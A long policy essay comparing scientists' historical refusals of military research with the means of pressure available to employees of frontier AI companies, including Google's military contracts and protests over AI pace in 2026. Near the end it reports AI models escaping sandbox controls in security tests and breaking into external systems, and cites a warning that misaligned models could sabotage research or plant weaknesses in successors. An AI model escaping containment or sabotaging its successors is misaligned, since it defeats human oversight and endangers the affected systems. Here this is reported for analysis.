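Congress was already cutting the funding requests for SDI before the pledge began, but it more than doubled the programme's money in two years. Senators also had other reasons to cut. The federal deficit was large, the space shuttle Challenger had exploded in January 1986, and the Soviet Union was offering arms reductions in return for limits on SDI. Nearly half the Senate asked for a smaller budget that year, and the two senators who organised the request presented the laboratory scientists' letter at a press conference. One Senate aide said Congress had heard from scientists who refused to work on SDI and from others who worked on it but were worried. He thought the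 two groups together gave the impression that the programme had been oversold.

Some opponents of SDI disliked the boycott. Jack Ruina of MIT, who had sat on the barrier committee with Kistiakowsky, was deeply concerned about the programme's goals. But in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he argued that scientists should judge one another's research on its merits, and that even informal pressure to refuse a sponsor for political reasons harmed academic life. A random poll of 549 physicists suggests similar unease. They opposed deploying the system by 62 per cent to 23, but 77 per cent favoured basic laboratory research on it, the kind of work university signers were refusing. The organisers could answer that the government was using even harmless research to advertise the programme. That justified a public refusal, but it did not fully address Ruina's concern for colleagues who disagreed.

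The organisers also found it hard to keep going. Weissman said that people burned out, especially once they seemed to have succeeded, and others were slow to take over.

### "Someone else will do it"

Defenders of weapons work have long argued that if one person refuses it, somebody else will do it. The physicist Eugene Wigner thought the hydrogen bomb would have existed by 1960 even if Edward Teller, its leading advocate, had never been born. Some Jasons went further and said that if good scientists stopped advising the Pentagon, it would turn to mediocre ones.

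Scientists and universities that refused weapons work could be replaced. Bridger reports that by the 1980s scientists at defence companies were more favourable to military programmes than other scientists were, which she attributes partly to doubters leaving. In 1970 Asa Knowles, the president of Northeastern University in Boston, told defence contractors that hiring his students would spare them "extremist attitudes", and Northeastern's research contracts grew sharply over the decade.

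Reagan launched SDI without consulting his science council, while Teller, who had promoted missile defence to him for years, had ready access to his officials. John Bardeen, who had won two Nobel prizes, resigned from the council in protest. Bridger thinks Teller's influence owed much to the weakness of official science advice. That advice was weak because President Nixon had abolished his science advisory committee in 1973, not because scientists had refused to serve. Nixon abolished it after one of its members, Richard Garwin, publicly opposed the ABM system and a supersonic airliner that Nixon wanted.

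Science for the People replied that the Jasons had never questioned the Pentagon's aims, only its methods. The response to a 1968 report supports this criticism. President Johnson's science advisers concluded that more bombing of North Vietnam would achieve little, and added six technical recommendations, including work on laser-guided bombs. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the recommendations but rejected the conclusions. If officials use insiders' technical skill and ignore their judgement, the insiders' scruples matter less.

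The best counterexample is a secret study that four scientists, including the physicist Freeman Dyson, wrote for Jason in 1967. They examined whether the United States should use small nuclear weapons in Vietnam and concluded that the political effects "could be catastrophic". Someone more hawkish might have advised differently, but Dyson never found out whether anyone had read the study.

Parnas accepted that his own resignation would not stop SDI. He argued that there would be no programme if everyone who knew it could not work refused to join. This is true, but nearly everyone would have to refuse, and SDI could hire people who believed in it or simply needed the work.

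Scientists who refused weapons work were probably harder to replace in West Germany, where 18 prominent ones said publicly in 1957 that they would not help make nuclear weapons. Science for the People credits them with stopping a government project. But West Germany had already promised its allies in 1954 not to make such weapons, so there was probably less of a project to stop than the magazine suggests.

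### Japan's declarations

A refusal is also stronger if the likely replacements have refused too, and Japan's scientists came closer to this than America's did. In 1950 the Science Council of Japan, the national body that represents researchers, declared that scientists would never take part in research for war. In 1967 it renewed the commitment and extended it to military research generally, after news that the US Army had helped to pay for a physics conference in Japan. The declarations had no legal force, but for decades most universities kept away from defence work. Japanese scientists also supplied more than 3,000 of the roughly 5,000 foreign signatures on the SDI pledge.

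For most of that time, universities gave up little by following the declarations, because the defence ministry offered them hardly any money. Japanese companies kept developing weapons. In 2015 the ministry began a grant programme open to universities, and its budget soon grew many times over. The council reaffirmed both declarations in 2017 and asked universities to vet applications for military funding. Applications from universities fell sharply, then recovered in the 2020s. Under a law passed in 2025, the council was to become a separate corporation in October 2026, and many scientists feared that it would lose its independence.

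The Japanese norm lasted much longer than any American pledge, and it still had an effect after the ministry started offering money. It worked partly because the council and the universities backed it, so young researchers did not have to refuse alone.

### Researchers at the University of California

Graduate researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, began organising against military research in the autumn of 2023, after Palestinian trade unions called for workers abroad to help stop arms reaching Israel. Two of them, Isabel Kain and Becker Sharif, describe the campaign in Labor Notes' *How UC Researchers Began Saying No to Military Work* (2024). The organisers first worked out which laboratories had DoD money and spent months urging people there to call meetings, but this was "largely fruitless". Many researchers were sympathetic but feared for their careers, and an outsider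 could not reassure them.

The organisers then turned to their own departments, astronomy and physics, starting with private conversations between friends. Many colleagues shared their views but had assumed that others would object. Members of both departments publicly pledged to refuse military funding and work on military projects, and 60 per cent of the physics graduate workers signed their department's statement. Kain and Sharif were reporting on their own campaign, and they do not say how many people gave up a grant. The departments they describe had ties to military research but not necessarily DoD funding, so many signers, like most of those who boycotted SDI, may never have been offered the money they pledged to refuse.

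Possible replacements were also plentiful. By the organisers' figures, universities received $7.4 billion from DoD in 2021. *The Battle for the Soul of American Science* (Hartung, 2024) reports that at least 14 universities received $100 million or more each in 2022. Pay at defence companies could also overcome moral objections. A Georgia Tech graduate whom Hartung quotes said that many of his friends were uneasy about weapons work, but that high pay "drives a lot of your moral disagreements with defense away".

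The Santa Cruz researchers therefore asked for transitional funding to support people while they moved out of research they found unacceptable. A new student group at MIT using SACC's old name had made a similar request in 1988, asking the institute to guarantee that nobody would lose funding for refusing military work. The University of California's academic workers, a union of 48,000 people, made transitional funding one of their demands when they went on strike in May 2024. A judge halted the strike in June.

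## Do the same means of pressure exist at AI companies?

Only some do. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable AI models, have no tenured professors or student body, and they get most of their money from investors and customers. The closest parallel with the universities of the late 1960s is that their experts are scarce. AI researchers are hard to replace, and many can now afford to resign, but AI systems are taking over a growing share of their work. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is the easiest company to examine because it had to publish details of its finances and ownership before it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

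### The owners

Teaching was central to MIT and Stanford, so protesters could argue that work on missile guidance and counterinsurgency did not belong there. MIT's review panel and Stanford's trustees both used a version of this argument. It does not work against a company that exists to do AI research, so critics have to argue instead that the company is breaking its own promises.

Anthropic has made promises that critics could use in this way. It is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' profits against the interests of people it affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the board.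 *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names the four current trustees. They include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who belongs to Jason, the advisory group that protesters picketed in 1972.

These trustees resemble a university's but have less power. The seven founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

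Protesters also cannot ask an AI company to divest its laboratory, as Stanford divested SRI, because the laboratory and the company are the same thing. They could press Amazon and Google to sell their stakes in Anthropic, but those shares have no votes. Even if the buyers gained votes, all the public shareholders together could never hold more than 49.9 per cent of them.

### Who could stop paying?

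In 1969 Congress could restrict all of DoD's university research with one sentence in a law, but no public funder matters nearly as much to AI today. U.S. private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Quartz.

Public money for AI comes almost entirely from DoD. *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026) cites an estimate that the potential value of DoD's AI spending rose from $269 million in 2022 to $4.3 billion in 2023, when it made up 95 per cent of all federal AI funding. The larger figure is only about 1.5 per cent of the private investment two years later. A new Mansfield Amendment could affect university researchers with DoD grants, but it would have little effect on the frontier companies.

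Anthropic's dispute with the government is a rough test of this. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products because it refused to allow DoD every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. DoD, now also called the Department of War, labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and that an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic warned investors that customers might delay or cancel purchases, but it still took in $16.8 billion between July and September. Growth slowed that quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes mostly to stronger competition. In November the company sold shares at a price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Losing the Pentagon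 would have been harder for the Instrumentation Laboratory.

Governments may be able to restrict computing power more easily than money. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by the university's AI institute, reports that the AI industry depends on one chip maker. The United States already limits exports of advanced chips to China, and Congress could in principle set conditions on their domestic use.

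The cost of computing also makes it hard for a company to change direction. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that Anthropic has committed to $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. By comparison, MIT worried about losing $5 million a year in overhead when it gave up the Instrumentation Laboratory. A company with commitments this large has far more reason to avoid research that customers will not pay for.

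### Votes, tenure and students

MIT's professors voted on the future of its laboratories, and Stanford's academic senate banned classified research. Anthropic's employees will receive a special class of shares that carry votes only on "certain limited matters". The employees cannot outvote the founders, but if Mowshowitz is right that employees' votes can help the founders overrule the trust, the founders have a reason to keep their staff's support.

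Company researchers also lack tenure, which protected many of the professors who protested in the 1960s. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia point out that this protection is unequal even in universities. Tenured professors can influence funding and partnerships, while early-career researchers have much less freedom and international students take extra risks if they protest.

The occupation of Stanford's Applied Electronics Laboratory depended on an open building and thousands of students who lived nearby, and a company's offices have neither. Students can still put pressure on their universities, where AI companies and their suppliers pay for some of the research. In 2026 UCLA's engineering school opened a $125 million semiconductor hub with partners including Meta and Broadcom. The Daily Bruin opinion column *UCLA's AI company ties come with responsibility. Researchers must reckon with that*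 (2026) urged researchers with such partnerships to consider the harm their work could do. A campus ban would probably have little effect on the leading models, since companies built more than 90 per cent of the notable models of 2025, according to United Nations University.

### Scarce experts

Refusing to work is more promising, because good AI researchers are scarce. In 1970 there were far more physicists than jobs for them, but most new AI PhDs had their pick of jobs in 2025, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025).

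Companies hired 77 per cent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada in 2022 and about 63 per cent in 2024, according to Wally Boston's *AI in Academia*, which summarises the Stanford index. The number of new PhDs rose by 22 per cent, so companies hired about as many people as before and universities hired the additional graduates. These figures cover all companies, and the frontier companies hire only some of these graduates.

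The supply of new experts may be shrinking. The Computing Research Association found that new doctoral enrolments in computer science fell 15 per cent in 2025 at the departments it tracks. Stanford HAI reports that 89 per cent fewer AI specialists now move to the United States than in 2017. Both trends should make a researcher who resigns harder to replace, as long as companies still need people with this training.

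Many researchers now own a large stake in their employer. Anthropic's 5,300 employees held shares and options worth about $232 billion at the offer price, an average of $44 million each, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*. Early employees own far more than recent ones. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million and 600 had more than $100 million.

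This wealth gives employees some of the protection that tenure gave professors. Employees other than the founders could sell 10 per cent of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35 per cent after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Someone with $10 million in stock could therefore raise $1 million on the first day and resign without needing another job, which the industrial physicists who opposed SDI in the 1980s could not do.

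But the shares also give employees a reason to stay quiet, because they keep most of their stock for now and a protest that damaged the company would make them and their colleagues poorer. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether many employees would leave, and two weeks later it was too early to tell.

Companies can also use shares to silence people who leave. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the condition after journalists reported it. This threat is weaker once a company is listed, because former employees can sell their shares on the open market.

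### An illustration: what if a tenth of the researchers refused?

Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 researchers leave because they refuse to continue the work, and the company replaces 80 of them within a year. These numbers are hypothetical.

After a year the company has 980 researchers, which leaves it 2 per cent short of staff. If the replacements arrive at a steady rate, though, the number of empty posts falls from 100 to 20 and averages 60, so the company loses 60 of its 1,000 person-years of work, or 6 per cent. If each new researcher also works at half speed for the first six months, the company loses about 15 more person-years, which brings the total to 7.5 per cent, or roughly one month's work.

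The damage would be greater if the 100 included people whom the others relied on, like the Instrumentation Laboratory's instrument specialists.

The effect on the industry also depends on where people go. If the 100 join rival companies, the industry loses nobody. If they leave the industry and the 80 replacements come from rivals, the rivals have empty posts and the industry is still 100 researchers short. Protesters who want to slow AI as a whole therefore need people to leave the field and few newcomers to be available to replace them.

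Automation changes the result. The table below measures work in units of one researcher's yearly output and leaves out the slow start of new recruits.

| Who does the research? | Total work a year | Work lost in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| People do all of it | 1,000 units | 60 units, or 6 per cent |
| AI systems do half | 2,000 units | 60 units, or 3 per cent |
| AI systems do nine-tenths | 10,000 units | 60 units, or 0.6 per cent |
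| AI systems do nine-tenths, but only under a researcher's direction | 10,000 units | 600 units, or 6 per cent |

In the second and third cases, the AI systems keep working without the missing people. The company might lose even less if it could buy enough computing power to have AI systems fill the empty posts. In the last case, each researcher directs a fixed amount of AI work, which stops when that person leaves. The refusal therefore removes the same percentage of the company's work as it would have before automation, but ten times as much work in total.

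The companies seem to be somewhere between the last two cases. Anthropic told investors that its models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including safety research. It also warned that models with the wrong aims could undermine this work or plant weaknesses in future models. Someone therefore has to check what the models do, and those who can are probably the hardest to replace.

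Mowshowitz thinks that the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI systems improve their successors, and that the company expects to fall behind its rivals if the plan fails. If the plan succeeds, Anthropic will need fewer researchers, and a researcher's refusal to work will harm it less. Researchers' scarcity therefore probably gives them more leverage now than it will in a few years.

### Competitors and open models

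If one company's researchers stopped, a rival would probably carry on the work, as with the Poseidon missile. "If OpenAI isn't developing the new insane chatbot, somebody else will," William Chang, a UCLA doctoral student, told the Daily Bruin.

The competition is also international. Quartz reports that American organisations released 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese ones released 30. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model led its closest Chinese rival by only 2.7 percentage points. If competitors are a few months behind, even a strike that completely shut down one company would probably delay the technology by only a few months.

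Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, also publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with enough computing power can then run and adapt the model. The best of these open models are some months behind the leading American ones. Employees cannot undo a release by refusing to work, because people who have copied the weights can keep using them.

Researchers at several companies could agree to refuse together, as Japan's scientists did, but it would be hard to extend such an agreement to China.

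### What could strengthen the researchers' position?

The Freedom of Information Act, which the Union of Concerned Scientists used against the Atomic Energy Commission, does not cover companies. United Nations University notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how much data they use or how long training takes for some of their largest models. A public listing gives outsiders more information, because a listed company has to report regularly to investors, who can sue if it misleads them. Researchers and journalists can now compare what Anthropic does with the risks listed in its prospectus, which Nolan counts at about 94 pages.

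Outsiders gain mostly information, though, because the founders' share gives the founders control. But this also makes Anthropic dependent on those seven people. According to Lichtenberg, the share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the group that holds it, so the departure of five would end their control. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share follows the public shareholders' votes. Employees who persuaded a few founders could therefore achieve more than a much larger number who resigned.

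Public alarm is another source of pressure. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over AI systems that improve themselves, and other researchers then said publicly that AI could cause human extinction. The public was already worried about jobs. The Decoder reports that only 23 per cent of Americans see AI's effect on the labour market as positive. But about half of American adults use AI, so many people rely on the products that worry them, whereas few had any personal use for the Poseidon missile. However, customers can stop paying an AI company, which Poseidon's opponents could not do.

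New laws could matter more than any of this, since they apply to competitors too. In 2025 California passed a law forbidding AI developers to punish employees working on safety for reporting serious dangers to the authorities. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover for breaking the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. These rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, even if it moves its research elsewhere.

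### Comparisons with other protests

European campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops also won against rich companies. In 1998 and 1999 the big British supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products, and in 1999 European governments stopped approving new GM crops for several years. The campaigners had advantages that critics of AI may lack. A few national governments could block approvals, some had Green ministers, and shoppers gained little from the crops.

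The victory was also regional. By 2018 European farmers grew about 0.1 million hectares of GM crops a year, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. The campaign kept the crops out of one market without stopping the technology, much as Stanford's ban removed secret research from one campus. Still, it succeeded by pressuring shops and governments, and did not need the companies' own scientists to refuse the work.

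It is easy to draw the wrong lesson from a single case. Successful protests may be easy to overlook, because abandoned technologies tend to look unpromising in hindsight. David Kaiser, the historian of the physics boom and bust, and Marc Aidinoff discuss nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and the lie detector in *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. They warn that no historical case is a perfect analogy for AI. They also doubt that scientists can restrain a technology on their own, because voluntary pauses have rarely been enough and researchers are poor at predicting how society will use their work.

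In 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to stop publishing discoveries about nuclear fission. Some journals agreed to hold papers back. Soviet physicists noticed that the papers had stopped appearing, took this as a sign that nuclear weapons were possible, and pressed their government to act. AI researchers who left in large numbers, or stopped publishing, could send rivals a similar signal.

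Kaiser and Aidinoff prefer the example of genetic engineering. In the mid-1970s biologists called a voluntary halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and their recommendations became the basis of federal guidelines in 1976. In Cambridge, the home of Harvard and MIT, a board that included ordinary citizens met twice a week through the autumn and questioned the scientists about their plans. In February 1977 the city passed its own ordinance, which went beyond the federal rules by requiring regular inspections and a biohazards committee.

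The scientists did not move away, and Cambridge became a centre of the biotechnology industry. The city's rules covered work in local laboratories, which inspectors could visit. A city could inspect a data centre in the same way, but the company could train its next model in another state, and people anywhere could use that model over the internet.

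## What have protests by AI researchers changed so far?

AI researchers have won several concessions from their employers, but the largest did not last. In 2018 Google's staff pushed the company into giving up a military contract and promising not to build AI for weapons. Google withdrew the promise in 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Department of Defense use its AI models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Since July 2026 researchers have also protested the speed and danger of AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI have since announced short pauses and proposed limits, but there is little evidence that their staff were the main reason.

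### Project Maven and Google's promise

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage and help identify targets. According to Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers*, they asked Google to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". Managers resisted at first and several employees resigned, but within a few months Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

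In June Google also published AI principles, in which it promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons meant mainly to injure people, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The petitioners had asked for more, since Google could still do other kinds of military work.

That autumn Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a DoD cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. But it also lacked some of the security clearances it needed, so the principles may not have been the deciding reason.

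Other companies took over the work. Palantir, a data analysis company, became Maven's main software supplier, and in 2024 DoD awarded it a contract worth up to $480 million for the system that grew out of the project. Microsoft won JEDI, although some of its employees had published a letter urging it to withdraw. Expecting the objection that another company would simply step in, they wrote that they "would ask workers at that company to do the same". DoD cancelled JEDI in 2021 and in 2022 divided its replacement among four companies, including Google.

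The protest had a more lasting effect on Google's reputation at the Pentagon. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that some officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had given in to its staff eight years earlier.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. He later told staff that the principles had not changed, and that Google still asked whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its harms. That test is much looser than the old promises, which ruled out some projects whatever their benefits. Google had made the promises on its own, so it could withdraw them without anyone else's agreement. Stanford's ban on classified research, which the academic senate controlled, lasted much longer.

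### The contract of April 2026

In early 2026, Anthropic refused a demand to allow "any lawful use" of its models. Every AI supplier received the same demand, and OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI accepted it.

While Google was negotiating a military contract, more than 600 of its employees signed a letter asking its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. The signers wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported that Google signed the contract hours after the letter became public. Within a week, about 1,000 people had signed the letter.

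The contract does mention the protesters' main concerns. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, under the contract, Google's AI "should not be used for" mass surveillance within the United States, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But lawyers told Nolan that this wording does not bind DoD. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, added that if a model's safety filters block something lawful that the government wants to do, Google has to adjust or remove them.

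OpenAI's staff got somewhat further over a similar contract. They protested, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Bullock thought OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, seemed to contain a real guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance. However, OpenAI has published only part of the contract, and other clauses may weaken the guarantee. The boycott may also have influenced OpenAI more than the staff protests did.

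Google's employees were in a weaker position than in 2018. After Maven, the company closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network, according to Laura Nolan, who had resigned over the project. Layoffs had made employees more cautious, and some did not know about the contract because Google never announced it internally. Managers could point out that most competitors had signed, and that Anthropic had suffered consequences for refusing. In a memo, Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. On 1 May the government named Google among eight companies with agreements covering classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

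### Alex Turner's attempt to change the contract

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent about three months trying to prevent this outcome. His *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) gives the most detailed account so far of a protest inside an AI company. He began protesting in January 2026, after federal immigration officers killed two people in Minneapolis and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the officers' department. He soon turned his attention to the military negotiations.

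Turner thought strikes and petitions would fail, because Google had ignored a large petition about its immigration contracts. He also doubted that the company would care if 100 ordinary engineers resigned. A few top researchers do much of the most important work in AI, so he looked for someone Google badly needed to keep. He chose Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

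In Turner's view, Google could have broken up a group of star researchers more easily than it could have dissuaded a single one. It could have offered large bonuses to a few of them, and the others, unsure who was still committed, would have decided that leaving on their own was pointless.

About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to oppose the contract. In March Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the government, along with other Google researchers whom Turner had helped recruit. A former official told the New York Times that the brief had added to worries in Washington that Google might back out again. Turner's campaign therefore seems to have made DoD more hesitant, at least for a few weeks.

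He also used his holiday to write 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules. They would have worked as follows:

- Google would refuse to support weapons that chose targets without human control, or AI profiling of whole populations, but could support uses such as missile defence.
- The chief scientist would appoint a seven-member body to review contracts. Google's cloud computing division, which sold the services, would have two of the seats.
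- The body could delay a contract by at most 10 days, and its advice to managers would be private.
- Managers could overrule it, but would have to disclose this in a yearly report to all AI staff.

The rules would not have prevented an unethical contract, but Google could not have signed one without many of its own staff finding out.

Turner took the proposal to a lunch with Dean on 17 March, but Dean did not take up the idea of leading the review body. On 1 April Turner sent it to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff assess it. They passed him to junior colleagues, who liked the proposal but said an answer would take months. Google signed less than four weeks after Turner wrote to Hassabis, and Turner found out from a group chat at 11.45 at night.

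He had no more success outside the company. At a conference in Paris in February, he asked Stuart Russell, a leading campaigner against autonomous weapons, to support Anthropic publicly. By Turner's account, Russell agreed to try, and his organisation, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, promised to poll its members on a statement. Neither the poll nor the statement appeared. The association's director told Turner that it could not act before the government's deadline for Anthropic, and later that Anthropic's own refusal had made a statement unnecessary. Russell had signed a general call for limits on military AI five months earlier. Scientists, like the physicists who signed the 1980s pledge against missile defence, seem to find it easier to refuse something in advance than to confront a particular employer or government.

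Turner's account is limited evidence. He left out most private conversations, including the one with Dean, and warned readers that they could not check his descriptions. Google's policy staff may have had reasons he never heard. His proposal was also less of a compromise than it looked. He admits that DoD would have rejected his terms, so adopting them would probably have meant giving up the contract, as Anthropic did.

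It is also unclear how much power Dean had. Turner infers from the weak contract that Dean never threatened to leave, but Dean might have made the threat and Google might not have believed him. Dean did leave in August, with several colleagues, to found a start-up. He said Pichai had tried over several meetings to keep them, so Turner was right that Google badly wanted him to stay. But no public evidence links his departure to the contract. Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) describes other problems at Google DeepMind that summer, when Hassabis also stepped down as chief executive to become chairman.

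### Resignations, a union and a gag clause

Turner left after Google signed. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android phone security, announced his resignation in June and said that management had lost its moral compass. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said in April that he was "incredibly ashamed" of the contract, and resigned in early October.

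Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had been using AI to make electricity grids more efficient, resigned on 20 October. She first objected to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to Israel's government. Google says this work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military uses. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that Liguori wrote to her team in 2025 asking to discuss Nimbus at a meeting, but a senior manager refused. When she posted news articles in internal channels, the company deleted any that contained the word "genocide". Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon contract, using sick leave and holiday until she resigned.

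When the BBC asked about the resignations, a Google spokesperson said that the company reviews all its public-sector contracts in the same way, including against its AI principles, and that employees can raise concerns safely, according to 王's *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (2026), a Chinese summary of the BBC's report. Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed unable to veto what DoD did with its AI and to know little about how DoD used it. Google described checks before it signs a contract, while Kirsch was mainly worried about what happens afterwards.

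Staff in Britain took a more collective approach in May, when they asked Google to recognise two trade unions to help end the American and Israeli militaries' use of its AI (AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026)). They also wanted the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, says theirs would be the first union at a frontier AI company. Some employees considered "research strikes", in which they would stop improving Google's models, much as MIT's scientists stopped work for a day in 1969. A union could give ordinary researchers some of the bargaining power that Turner thought only stars had, but it cannot easily force a company to cancel a contract with another country's government.

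The clearest change at Google in 2026 was to its staff's freedom to protest. Google DeepMind's staff had signed contracts forbidding them for life to criticise the company, a rule Liguori broke by speaking to reporters. In early November Google told its British staff that it would not enforce the clause against people who had left, and it eased the terms for new employees, as IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported. The clause remains in older contracts, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), and researchers want Google to remove it. They have good reason to, since Google could withdraw its assurance as it withdrew its weapons promise.

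Google also stopped bidding for a drone contract after an internal ethics review. Turner took this as evidence that the review sometimes works. But he pointed out that reviewers can only assess uses they know about, and the April contract allows any lawful use without requiring DoD to tell Google what those uses are.

### Protest about speed and danger

Other researchers object less to particular customers than to how quickly their companies are building more powerful AI. Their protests grew after OpenAI's models got around the controls isolating them during a security test in July 2026 and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered real systems in three similar tests.

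Later that month, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter to the US government. Euronews' *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among their employers. They wanted tools for slowing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Asking the government made sense because a company that slowed down alone would expect its rivals to overtake it.

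OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training while they investigated the incidents. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, says this was partly a response to the growing concern. The break-ins gave the companies a strong reason to pause anyway, so the letter may have added little. The pause was also brief, at least at OpenAI, which began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released on 28 August.

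Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 7 September after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He said that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed they had to reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, before less careful rivals did.

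Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time two senior colleagues who were staying at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of what Coxon said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said the more senior employees were the most worried, but commercial pressure and fear of competitors kept the companies from stopping.

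Coxon's resignation attracted far more attention than earlier ones. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) argues that the public was more willing to listen after the Hugging Face break-in and AI's recent successes in mathematics. Coxon had also arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal. Lambert thinks Coxon was sincere, but that living among like-minded people distorts how staff at the leading companies see the future. He considers human extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, and thinks cyberattacks on essential services are a more reasonable worry.

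Some security specialists also prefer a narrower response. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall (2026, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*) that the incidents so far had generally been security failures, and that better security might be the more practical place to start. He conceded that alignment looked much harder than his own work. Anthropic at first described its incidents mainly as operational failures. After finding a fourth, it put more emphasis on the models' own reckless reasoning, which moved its account closer to Coxon's.

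### The November statements on pacing

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks and would use the time to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

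The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, though he offered to work on the problem with them. Because OpenAI had only proposed an agreement, its statement did not yet commit it to slowing down.

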